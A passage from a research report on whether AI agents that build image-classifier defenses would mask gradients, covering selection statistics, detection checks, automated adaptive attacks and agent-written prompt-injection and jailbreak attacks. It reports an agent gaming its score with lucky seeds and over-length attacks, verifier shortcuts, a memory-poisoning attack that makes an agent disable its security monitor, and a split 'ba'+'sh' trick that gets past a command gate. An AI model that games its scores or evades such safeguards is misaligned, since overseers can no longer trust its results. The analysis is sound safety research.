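They also found that a random starting point only postpones the problem, raising the largest limit at which one-step training worked from 6 levels to 9. At 10 levels, robust accuracy was zero. Training with two-step PGD collapsed too, at larger limits. Even a one-layer network with four filters collapsed, because one filter had learned to amplify tiny amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero made most of the network's gradients consistent again. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021)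 reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

The problem is still open several years after these results. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a collapsed network can resist one-step changes of 6 levels but fail against changes of only 2. They blame training attacks that always use the same step size. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to respond to. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, the attack already lowers the loss on a few training images when it should raise it.

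*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) fits the comparison with reward hacking less well. In Pan's account, a network's weights drift toward masked gradients because the training loss hardly changes along the way, not because masking lowers it. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed. In one such interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5% and ended no lower, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%.

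In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a loop that ranks networks by accuracy under a weak attack could still select the collapsed network.

The first premise is too strong as a general rule, though, because well-designed one-step training can produce real robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradients are reliable early in training, so these networks become robust first and masked later. On CIFAR-10, one-step training worked about as well as PGD for perturbation limits of up to 6 levels. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 21 training methods under identical conditions, and several one-step methods nearly matched the best version of PGD training. One of them, LIET, kept 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, compared with 50.49% after 7,027 seconds for PGD.

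These experiments support the weaker premise that masked networks are close to robust ones and easy to reach by accident. Pan found another example while designing a training loss that penalized differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. When the loss compared the attacked image with the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image, it rewarded the network for flattening the gradient that the attack used, which destroyed the network's robustness.

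Real improvements are small, which is another reason to believe the weaker premise. Pan's finished method beat the strongest earlier one-step method, LIET, by 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.51 and 0.59 points on two harder datasets. A rounding layer takes one line of code and can add tens of points to a score based on raw gradients. An agent that finds a 20-point gain is therefore more likely to have masked gradients than to have made a breakthrough.

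### Selection among many candidates

Suppose that 5% of an agent's candidates are masked and that every masked candidate outscores every honest one. The winner is then honest only if all n candidates are honest:

> P(winner is masked) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of masking gradients, the chance that at least one does is 5% for one candidate, 92% for 50 and over 99.9% for 150. The chance rises because the agent tries more candidates, not because it becomes more likely to propose masking in any one of them.

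Even a good check can still miss a masked candidate when an agent tries many. If 5% of candidates are masked and the check catches 95% of those, each candidate has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of being masked and passing. After 150 candidates, the chance that at least one is masked and passes is 1 − 0.9975¹⁵⁰, or 31%. A check that catches 99% lowers this to 7%.

The 5% figure is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If only 1% of candidates were masked and there were no check, the winner of 150 would still be masked 78% of the time. The result depends much more on the assumption that masked candidates always score higher.

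To relax that assumption, suppose honest scores follow a bell curve with an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and masked scores follow the same curve shifted toward higher scores. The table shows the chance that the winner is masked, again assuming that 5% of candidates are masked and there is no check.

| Average advantage of masked candidates | 1 candidate | 50 candidates | 150 candidates |
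|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 points | 5% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 points | 5% | 63% | 82% |
| Always higher | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

When masking gives a candidate an advantage of 2 points, honest candidates still usually win, because there are so many of them. The best of about 140 honest candidates typically scores 5 points above the honest average, and a masked candidate has to be lucky to beat that. The check is also much more useful in this case. If it catches 95% of masked candidates, the chance that one wins falls from 35% to about 2%.

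The calculation also treats candidates as independent, but they wouldn't be in a loop that refines earlier results. Suppose the 150 candidates are really ten ideas with fifteen versions each, and an idea is either masked in all its versions or in none. The chance of a masked winner is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, even if masked candidates always beat unmasked ones. But if a masked candidate takes the lead early, the agent will build on it and later candidates will inherit the layer that hides the gradient, so the share of masked candidates would climb well above 5%.

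### Whether the score rewards masking

The size of the advantage depends on the attack used for scoring. A collapsed network can score 40 points above the next best under FGSM or three-step PGD, so the "always higher" row applies there, but the same network may score lowest under a stronger attack.

Pan and Yao's benchmark contains a small version of the loop. Each training run makes 100 passes through the data, and an automatic rule keeps the version of the network with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. The rule works fairly well with plain FGSM training. When a collapse occurs, the PGD score falls steeply, so the rule keeps an earlier version. The selected networks had 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

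The rule appears to have failed with ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear. Over three runs, ELLE averaged 50.74% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Those figures fit two runs near 47% under AutoAttack and one near 3%. On that reading, the run near 3% had scored about 47% under ten-step PGD and 37% under fifty-step PGD.

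Pan's method had the same problem before Pan added a safeguard. Two of four runs collapsed, and Pan describes them as masked. The other two averaged 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack and all four averaged 29.1%, so the collapsed runs averaged only about 7.5%. Both collapsed networks had presumably been more robust earlier in training, so the rule seems to have kept masked versions instead of earlier, unmasked ones.

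Ten-step PGD, a moderately strong attack, can also rank whole methods wrongly. In this benchmark, SSAT, a one-step method, scored 4 points higher than plain PGD training under ten-step PGD but 6 points lower under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao don't establish whether masking explains this. Still, a loop that chose among all 21 methods by ten-step PGD would have picked LIET, which was within about half a point of the best AutoAttack result.

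Scoring with AutoAttack would remove most of these cases, including the bad ELLE run. A masked defense would have to make all four of its attacks fail at once, often enough to outscore defenses that don't mask gradients. K-Winners-Take-All partly succeeded, but its 18.50% accuracy wouldn't win a search in which adversarial training reaches 45% to 50%. The third premise is therefore clearly true for loops that use weak attacks, but with AutoAttack it holds only for masking that the suite badly misses. Such masking may be rare, but a search that tries many ideas is well suited to finding it.

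An agent with a fixed amount of compute could end up favoring weaker tests, because they let it test many more candidate defenses. Wong and colleagues evaluated their networks with 50 steps of PGD from each of 10 starting points, which takes 500 gradient computations per image, while FGSM takes one.

### Checks that could remove masked candidates

The fourth premise describes a carelessly built loop. Wong and colleagues found that they could detect catastrophic overfitting by running just five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images after each pass through the data. Stopping training at that point raised the network's accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 38.86%.

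Teymourian and colleagues propose an even cheaper check, called PertAlign. It compares the gradient at the attack's starting point x′ with the gradient after the attack's step δ:

> PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓ L(x′, y), ∇ₓ L(x′ + δ, y) )

If the loss is nearly straight, the two gradients point the same way and the value is close to 1. If the loss bends sharply, the value drops toward 0. Training already computes almost everything the check needs. In their experiment, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Their training method uses a similar measurement to adjust its step size, and they report that it consistently prevents the collapse.

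Pan's safeguard resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with the safeguard collapsed, but Pan calculates that this result is consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The outcome also depends on the threshold. In one run, resetting after a fall of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while waiting for a fall of 10 points led to 7.94%. Another collapsed run kept a high PGD score on the held-out images throughout, and Pan knows of no measurement on those images that would have revealed the collapse.

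Most of these checks detect a sudden loss of robustness. A defense that rounds its inputs has useless gradients from the first batch, so there is no sudden change. PertAlign wouldn't reliably catch it either, because a cosine is undefined when both gradients are zero, and a program might skip those images or report any value. A loop would need other checks for this kind of masking, such as BPDA or attacks that don't use gradients.

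If the loop rejects candidates that fail a check, the check becomes part of what the agent optimizes. The masked candidates that remain are the ones the check misses, and an agent that learns from rejections may produce more of them. A check that caught 95% of masked candidates when first measured may therefore catch a smaller share later in the search.

### Human authors also searched

People who build defenses also try many variants and publish the best. Pan writes that the strongest published one-step methods are "chosen as much for their luck as for their design". Human researchers adopted the standard rule of keeping the best of 100 versions from one training run, and conferences then select among the papers they submit.

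The human base rate therefore already includes the effect of selection. In the simplest calculation, where 5% of candidates mask gradients and a masked candidate always wins, a search through 26 variants selects a masked defense 73% of the time, which matches the rate estimated from the 2018 survey. Nobody counted the variants tried for the ICLR 2018 defenses, and most of the masking came from the central idea of the defense, not from a chance variant, so 26 isn't an estimate of how many were tried. But starting from 73% and adding the whole rise from 5% to 99.9% would count selection twice.

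An AI agent would hide gradients more often than human authors only because it tries more candidate defenses, and the size of this effect depends on how much higher masked candidates score than unmasked ones. If masked candidates always beat unmasked ones, going from 26 candidates to 150 raises the chance that the winner is masked from 73% to nearly 100%. If masked candidates have a 2-point advantage, going from 50 candidates to 150 raises that chance only from 27% to 35%.

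Longer searches are feasible. In 2020, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, training 150 candidates takes 15 hours. With seven-step PGD training, which takes about 17.5 minutes per candidate, it takes less than two days. A human team could have run that many too, but somebody would have had to think of 150 changes, write the code and read the results. An agent does this work faster and more cheaply, so agents probably differ from people in how many candidates they try rather than in how they choose among them.

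### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a different reason to trust agents' results less. It is about using agents for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, and it assumes that the agents aren't trying to sabotage that work.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success, from crisp tasks such as proving a theorem, where people can verify the result. Human judgment is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, and researchers of any kind will make errors there that nobody detects.

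Agents' errors will probably be harder to find than human authors' errors, partly because training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that don't resemble human mistakes, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they can produce more work than reviewers have time to read carefully. More advanced systems may also rely on arguments that people can't follow.

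When an agent builds many defenses and keeps those that score best, the remaining errors are concentrated among those the score doesn't reflect, just as selecting for approval concentrates errors where reviewers can't find them. Also, 150 candidates built by one model and tested with one set of attacks share the weaknesses of both, so high scores across a family of candidates are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

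The rest of the argument applies less well here, because people can test a finished defense by attacking it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors in fields where hypotheses are easy to test. They think alignment is different because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Researchers can attack an image classifier in a laboratory as often as they like, and anyone can check a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered images.

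*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly limits its results to alignment tasks that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that these results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

Building a defense involves both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Trying to break the defense is crisp because success is easy to check, but deciding whether a failed attack is evidence of real robustness is fuzzy because it takes judgment. Seven ICLR 2018 papers got that judgment wrong, and their reviewers accepted them.

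A larger number of candidates makes this worse. If 5% of 150 candidates mask their gradients and always outscore the rest, seven or eight masked defenses would on average rank above the best unmasked one. Someone who attacked the defenses one at a time, starting from the top, would have to break all of these before reaching an unmasked one. One attack may be enough if they all mask gradients the same way, but if each uses a different method, checking the output of a single search would take roughly as much work as the ICLR 2018 survey.

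## Reasons an AI agent would hide gradients less often

Some of the attacks that broke defenses from 2017 to 2020 didn't exist when those defenses were built. Writing a new attack for each defense took a lot of skilled work. Researchers had little reason to try hard to break their own defenses, and a defense with a high score was easier to publish. An AI agent need not face any of these obstacles, so its defenses might mask gradients less often than the 73% estimated from the 2018 survey.

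### Knowing the attacks

The 2018 failures happened partly because developers didn't know about the attacks that would break their defenses. The developers of thermometer encoding couldn't have tested it against BPDA, because Athalye and colleagues introduced that attack in the same paper that broke the defense. A current model has probably seen the paper and its code in training, and an agent loop can also provide both directly.

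Ignorance explains much less by 2020, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses without needing new tools. Clear cases of gradient masking were also rarer among those thirteen than in 2018, perhaps partly because researchers knew more about it.

How an agent receives the knowledge seems to matter. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defenses, some of which people had already broken. Giving an agent the paper that described the earlier break didn't significantly improve its success rate. Giving it the paper on the defense didn't help either and sometimes hurt, because agents usually got stuck before they could use its contents.

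Working code helps much more. The agents in *Claudini* started with 33 existing attacks on language models and the score of each, while comparison runs started with one older attack and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 without it (lower is better for the attacker). GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it.

None of this shows that an agent would check its own defense for gradient masking. An agent may know that a black-box attack should never beat a white-box one, but comparing the two takes compute and can't raise a score that comes only from white-box PGD. An agent that knows the 2018 papers also knows which layers stop PGD, and it could use that knowledge to mask gradients on purpose.

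The *Claudini* runs suggest that an agent can start gaming its score when it runs out of real improvements. After about 95 versions in one run, Opus 4.6 began exceeding the length limit for its attacks, searching for lucky random seeds and starting each run from the previous best result. The attacks' training loss fell dramatically, but they didn't work better on held-out requests. A model that can write these algorithms can surely recognize that a lucky seed isn't a better algorithm, but the score didn't reward it for using that knowledge.

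*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar gap between knowing and checking. Language models often failed to correct errors in their own answers that they could correct when the errors came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Prompting them with the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models were older and the errors much simpler than a masked gradient, but the result is a reason to make the loop run the five warning-sign checks every time rather than leave them to the agent.

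### Automating adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. That doesn't quite follow, since a program can use a different strategy for each defense if somebody gives it enough strategies.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues built such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). It first looks for a version of the defended network that is easier to attack, by trying BPDA everywhere it can and trying to delete each layer whose output has the same size as its input. Next, it tests 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss function on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, tests those on more images, and repeats until one is left. It then searches for two more attacks that work on the images the earlier ones missed. An adversarial example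 counts only if it also fools the original network.

The program clearly beat AutoAttack on 10 of 24 models, finding adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. On the other 14, it did about equally well and typically took half the time. The biggest gain was against a detector by Stutz and colleagues, which kept 77.64% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 26.87% under a sequence of eight attacks that the program found. The lowest accuracy reported in the detector's original paper, which included an adaptive attack, was 31.6%, so the automated search attacked this defense more effectively than its builders had.

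The program also undid some kinds of masking. Its attack on thermometer encoding cut accuracy to 18.5% when it treated the encoding's slope as 1, and to 3.7% when it instead trained a small network to imitate the encoding and used that network's gradients.

Some defenses took far more computation to break. One was an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, tested against attacks limited to changes of 4 brightness levels. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 64.91%, and the program reduced it to 63.56% at the usual time limit. When each attack had 30 seconds per image, the program reduced it to 17.70%. A builder who stopped at the usual limit would have accepted a figure at least 45 points too high.

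Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only part of the work. The program can use only the techniques in its library, and they expected people to keep inventing new types of attack.

### Agents against published defenses

An agent that writes its own code isn't limited to a fixed set of techniques. Carlini and colleagues tested such agents on 75 image defenses. They filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 distinct defenses with public code, and got the code for 46 papers to run, which gave 51 implementations. The other 24 defenses are tidy re-implementations from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and a defense counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half of its clean accuracy.

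Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported the last two rows of this table in the conference version of the same paper.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

No attacker could break 100% of the defenses if some of them work. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under twenty-step PGD, would count as unbroken.

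Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 of the 51 real implementations, and half of those failures came from not getting the code to run in a usable form. It got 31 running, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A defense-building agent would mostly avoid trouble running the code, because it would be attacking code it had just written.

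The other 20 failures all involved missing or useless gradients. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent invented one, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. When PGD followed a misleading gradient, the agent never found the right fix. So once the code ran, the agents failed to get past hidden gradients, which is the task that matters here.

The attacks were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, so attacking 150 candidates would cost $77 to $561. But an attacker that misses most masked defenses does little good in a long search. In the earlier example, 5% of the 150 candidates are masked, and masked candidates always score highest. If the attacker caught 37% of them, the search would still pick a masked defense about 99% of the time.

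The success rate on real code more than doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, and models have improved considerably since then. Today's agents would probably break more of the 51 defenses, though the 2025 results don't show how many of those that mask gradients would be among them.

### Agents against language models

*Claudini* reports more recent results, from attacks on language models. In one experiment, the best agent-written attack got past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens requests for harmful content, on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best of the 33 existing attacks. A second, independent run reached 75%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-written attacks succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing attack after automated tuning. The agents had developed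 these attacks on unrelated models.

The agents made most of their progress by combining existing attacks and adjusting their settings, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. Existing gradient attacks already worked part of the time against both targets, so the agents had something to improve. They may not have that starting point against an image defense that masks its gradients.

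*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used no gradients. Sixteen agents in eight teams shared notes and rankings while searching for text that would make a target model take an action its user hadn't asked for. They had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, they failed in 66% of the scenarios against another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, 10% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1% against each of three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

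Human attacks from a public competition worked on the recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the swarm tried to trigger random, mostly harmless actions, which a model may resist less strongly, and Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini models' usual external protections.

Stronger attackers succeeded more often and relied less on past attacks. Each attacker had 150 tries per scenario against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A stored set of successful strategies raised the success rate from 9% to 27% when the attacker was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 65% to 66% when it was Argon. Argon reached 95% when it started with no strategies and could save its own successes for later scenarios. A strong agent may therefore need a library of human methods less than the *Claudini* results suggest, at least when it gets a numerical score for how close each attempt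 came.

These results refute the 2020 claim as Tramèr and colleagues worded it. Programs and agents can now tailor attacks to a particular defense without a person, and some of those attacks beat the ones people designed. The reason behind the claim holds up better, because an attacker still has to work out why an attack is failing. An agent improving a known attack can see whether each change helped. But against a defense that returns gradients of zero, changing PGD's step size, loss function or number of steps makes almost no difference, so the agent can't tell from the score what to fix. Yao and colleagues' program avoids this problem by trying BPDA everywhere, which works only if BPDA can undo that kind of masking.

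### When the builder tests its own defense

An agent has no career or reputation to protect, but a loop can give it the same incentive as an ambitious author, because adding another attack to the test can never raise its score. Authors who claimed too much risked having someone break their defense in public, but an agent doesn't face that risk if the loop simply returns the top-scoring defense.

The loop's designer can remove the conflict by giving the two jobs to separate agents with opposed scores. The builder tries to raise accuracy under attack, and the attacker tries to lower it:

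> max over defenses d of [ min over attacks a of A(d, a) ]

A(d, a) is the accuracy of defense d under attack a. This is the same nested structure as adversarial training, with agents in place of gradient steps. It has the same weakness, because a builder paired with a weak attacker may produce defenses that stop only that attacker.

The main objection is that the two agents may share blind spots, especially if they are copies of one model. If the builder wrongly concludes that rounding removes small perturbations, its copy may make the same mistake and not look for a way around the rounding.

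Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found that some of a model's blind spots come from the role a claim appears under rather than from the model itself. They placed a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work, then presented the same claim word for word as a user message, tool output or system memory entry. In ten of twelve settings, models explicitly rejected the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it seemed to come from outside. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, flagged 53.3% of arithmetic errors in its own reasoning and 93.3% of the same errors in a user's message.

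The models often reached the right final answer with or without the change, so it increased error reporting more than accuracy. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a separate session for a similar reason, though it doesn't measure the blind spot directly.

Kurakin and colleagues' results also count against the objection. Gemini 4 Argon was the most successful attacker against itself, succeeding in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries. The four other models in the comparison succeeded in less than 4%. They were weaker, and any advantage they had from being different models did not make up for that.

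Using several different attackers may still help. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) found that three attacker models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The three together had three times as many attempts, which could explain some or all of the gain.

Giving a second copy of the model the role of attacker helps catch errors that the model can recognize once it looks at them properly. It won't help with a type of gradient masking that neither copy understands. Rewarding the attacker for breaking the defense helps in that case only by giving it a reason to keep searching.

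Two attempts to develop defenses and attacks together had mixed results. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a guard against prompt injection alongside an attacker that kept changing. On AutoDojo, an adaptive test that the guard hadn't trained on, attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against the guard and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write attacks and defenses for driving software and a humanoid robot over eight generations. The defenders learned to recover from particular attacks, but the experiments didn't establish lasting robustness.

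### Hacker-fixer loops

The closest tested analogue is benchmark repair. Many benchmarks for AI agents use a verifier, a program that checks whether a submission solves the task, and agents can sometimes pass without solving it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found such shortcuts in 323 of 1,968 tasks.

Their remedy uses three agents. A hacker looks for a way to pass the verifier without solving the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to make sure the verifier still accepts real solutions. In this report's terms, the verifier corresponds to the defense, the hacker to the attacker, the fixer to the builder, and the solver to a test of clean accuracy.

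Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash on KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors. They then tested the repaired verifier with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some versions, the hacker could read the verifier's code, or fixers working on different tasks could share their repairs.

| Version of the loop | Published exploits that worked | New attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
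|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Hacker can't read the code, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Hacker reads the code, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Hacker reads the code, with sharing | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| The same, before a final correction | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The hacker that couldn't read the code ran out of ideas after two rounds, and the loop labeled the verifier robust. But more than half of the published exploits still worked, and Claude Opus 4.7, another strong model, succeeded 61% of the time, as often as before the repairs. Many researchers who built image defenses made the same mistake when they took a failed attack as evidence of robustness. Giving the hacker the code nearly eliminated the problem, which is a good reason to give an attacker agent full white-box access.

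The last row shows why the honest solver matters. For this benchmark, Zhong and colleagues replaced the honest solver with one fixed reference solution to save time. That solution never used a standard programming function that most real solutions need, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked the function. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. Acceptance of honest solutions returned to 98% only after the researchers showed the fixer which ones were failing and had it loosen the rules.

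The loop was less successful on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. The success rate of new attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but the rate for exploits proposed by human researchers fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Zhong and colleagues attribute the weaker protection against human exploits to creative leaps that agents currently miss.

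An attacker agent for image defenses might have a similar gap. It would probably remove much of the gradient masking that BPDA or EOT can undo, including some that human authors missed in 2018 and 2020. The masked defenses that remain would then more often be ones that need a new diagnosis.

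## What has been measured of agents that build defenses

To measure an agent's masking rate directly, we would need agents to build image-classifier defenses and someone to design an attack for each one. Evidence from agents that defended language models, and from counts of cheating by research agents, is only indirectly relevant to that rate, but it shows how well agent-built defenses hold up when the attack changes and what agents do when they have only a score to guide them.

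### Security rules that a model rewrites after failures

HARD, the system described in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, protects an AI agent that can run commands and edit files. It edits two parts of the software around the agent's language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) but doesn't change the model itself. One part is a written security policy that the model reads with every task. The other is a gate, a list of text patterns that the software uses to block any matching command before it runs.

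The loop starts by attacking the agent, and a second language model decides which attacks succeeded. A third model reads each successful attack and assigns it to the policy or the gate, depending on which could have stopped it. Working through eight failures at a time, the third model then rewrites the policy or adds patterns to the gate. The defense is finished after five rounds. HARD's developers ran the loop on half of the attack tasks and reported results on the other half.

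Their main benchmark was *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In its "direct prompt injection" tasks, the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful. The paper classifies about 39% of these requests as undisguised and 37% as coming with an invented excuse, such as an emergency. The rest hide the harm inside technical instructions, legitimate chores or encoded text.

The table shows the share of these attacks that succeeded against an undefended agent, three human-written defenses, and three versions of HARD.

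| Defense | Fixed requests | Requests rewritten against the target | Harm spread over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 36.1% | 30.9% |
| OpenClaw Shield | 36.1% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| SecureClaw | 66.3% | 41.0% | 27.7% |
| ClawKeeper | 63.9% | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| HARD, gate only | 53.0% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| HARD, policy only | 16.9% | 27.7% | 4.8% |
| HARD, both | 12.1% | 26.5% | 12.1% |

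Against fixed requests, the full version of HARD does far better than any defense written by hand. The paper's text gives its figure as 15.4% instead of 12.1%, and both may be correct. The test set has 83 tasks, so 12.1% could come from a single run (about 10 out of 83) and 15.4% from an average over four runs (51 out of 332).

The middle column comes from an attacker that keeps the harmful goal but rewrites the request. It picks a strategy, tries a version in a fresh copy of the environment, reads the agent's response and the judge's feedback, and revises. Only the strongest version it finds counts. Under this attack, HARD's lead over no defense shrinks from 54.2 points to 9.6. Its lead over ClawKeeper, the best handcrafted defense in that column, is 3.6 points, or three tasks out of 83.

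Those differences are small enough to be due to chance. HARD's developers ran the fixed attacks four times and tested the differences for significance, but they report no repeat runs or significance tests for the adaptive attacks. Attacks succeeded 30 times out of 83 with no defense and 22 times out of 83 with HARD. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, a standard 95% interval for HARD's benefit runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points.

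### An adaptive attack that does worse

The first row of the table is odd because rewriting the requests lowered the attacker's success against the *undefended* agent from 66.3% to 36.1%. An attacker who is free to adapt can always send the original request unchanged, so a proper adaptive attack should do at least as well as the fixed one on the same tasks. For image classifiers too, it was a warning sign when an attack did worse than a more restricted version of itself.

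The paper doesn't explain the drop, which may be due to differences in the tasks. HARD's developers added requests from a second benchmark, AgentHazard, to the fixed set, and these probably make up most of its 165 requests. At most 101 of *AgentCanary*'s 496 tasks can be direct requests, because the other 395 belong to its three other kinds of attack, and the published percentages fit a total of 46. But both columns fit a test set of 83, which suggests that the adaptive attack may have started from the same goals.

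If the tasks are the same, the rewriting probably weakened the attack. AgentHazard breaks a harmful goal into steps that each look harmless, so an attacker that restates the goal in its own words could easily make the harm more obvious. The description of the attack does not indicate that the original request stayed among the candidates.

How much of HARD's advantage remains depends on which explanation is right. If the tasks are the same and an attacker can use whichever of the two requests works on each, the attacker succeeds at least 66.3% of the time against no defense. Against HARD, it succeeds between 26.5% and 38.6% (12.1% + 26.5%) of the time. HARD's advantage is then at least 27.7 points, about half of the original lead rather than a fifth. HARD would also beat all three handcrafted defenses, since this attacker gets past each of them at least 42.2% of the time. If the tasks differ,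 the columns can't be combined this way, and the 9.6 points are the only usable estimate.

The attack was fairly weak. The attacker worked from the agent's responses and the judge's feedback, and the paper's description mentions no access to the policy or the gate's patterns. An attacker who could read the policy could look for its exceptions. In one case the paper describes, the evolved policy made an exception for authorized administrators. A request for a list of programs that run with elevated privileges got through because the attacker called it an audit, though nobody had checked the authorization.

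### Patterns that fit only the attacks already seen

The failure is clearest in the gate-only version. The third column of the table covers attacks that spread the harm over several turns of conversation, each of which looks reasonable. Over five rounds of learning from such attacks, this version went from no patterns to 97. The attack success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the 82 tasks the gate learned from (11 fewer successes), but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the 83 held-out tasks (2 fewer).

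For example, in one attack on the full version, the attacker tried to start "bash", a program that runs arbitrary commands. Over several turns, it had the agent store "ba" under one name and "sh" under another, then asked it to run the two joined together. The gate had 18 patterns at that point, and none matched because the word "bash" never appeared in the command. The policy-only version had learned a general rule about disguised commands, and it refused.

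The policy-only version did better overall in that column, with 4.8% against 12.1% for the full version. HARD's developers suspect that the gate handled failures from which the policy could have learned a broader rule. A loop that fixes each failure in the easiest way can therefore do better on old attacks while producing a worse defense.

The main text describes the adaptive results as robustness beyond the static patterns used to build the defenses, but the appendix tracks the defense's progress on a training half of the multi-turn attacks. This implies that the defense had already learned from attacks of that kind. If so, the third column measures how well HARD handles new examples of a familiar kind of attack, and an unfamiliar kind could succeed more often.

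In all these cases, the gate's patterns work as written, but attackers get past them with attacks they don't cover. The image defenses that were tuned to the attacks their builders had used failed in the same way.

### Blocking the attack and the user's task with it

HARD's developers also swapped the model that rewrites the defense against memory contamination, an attack in which an attacker plants a malicious rule in the agent's stored notes. The user makes an ordinary request, such as a performance test "according to my standard procedure", and the planted rule requires the agent to switch off its security monitor first.

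| Model that rewrote the defense | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.9% | 85.9% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7% | 85.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13.5% | 74.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 7.2% | 94.9% |

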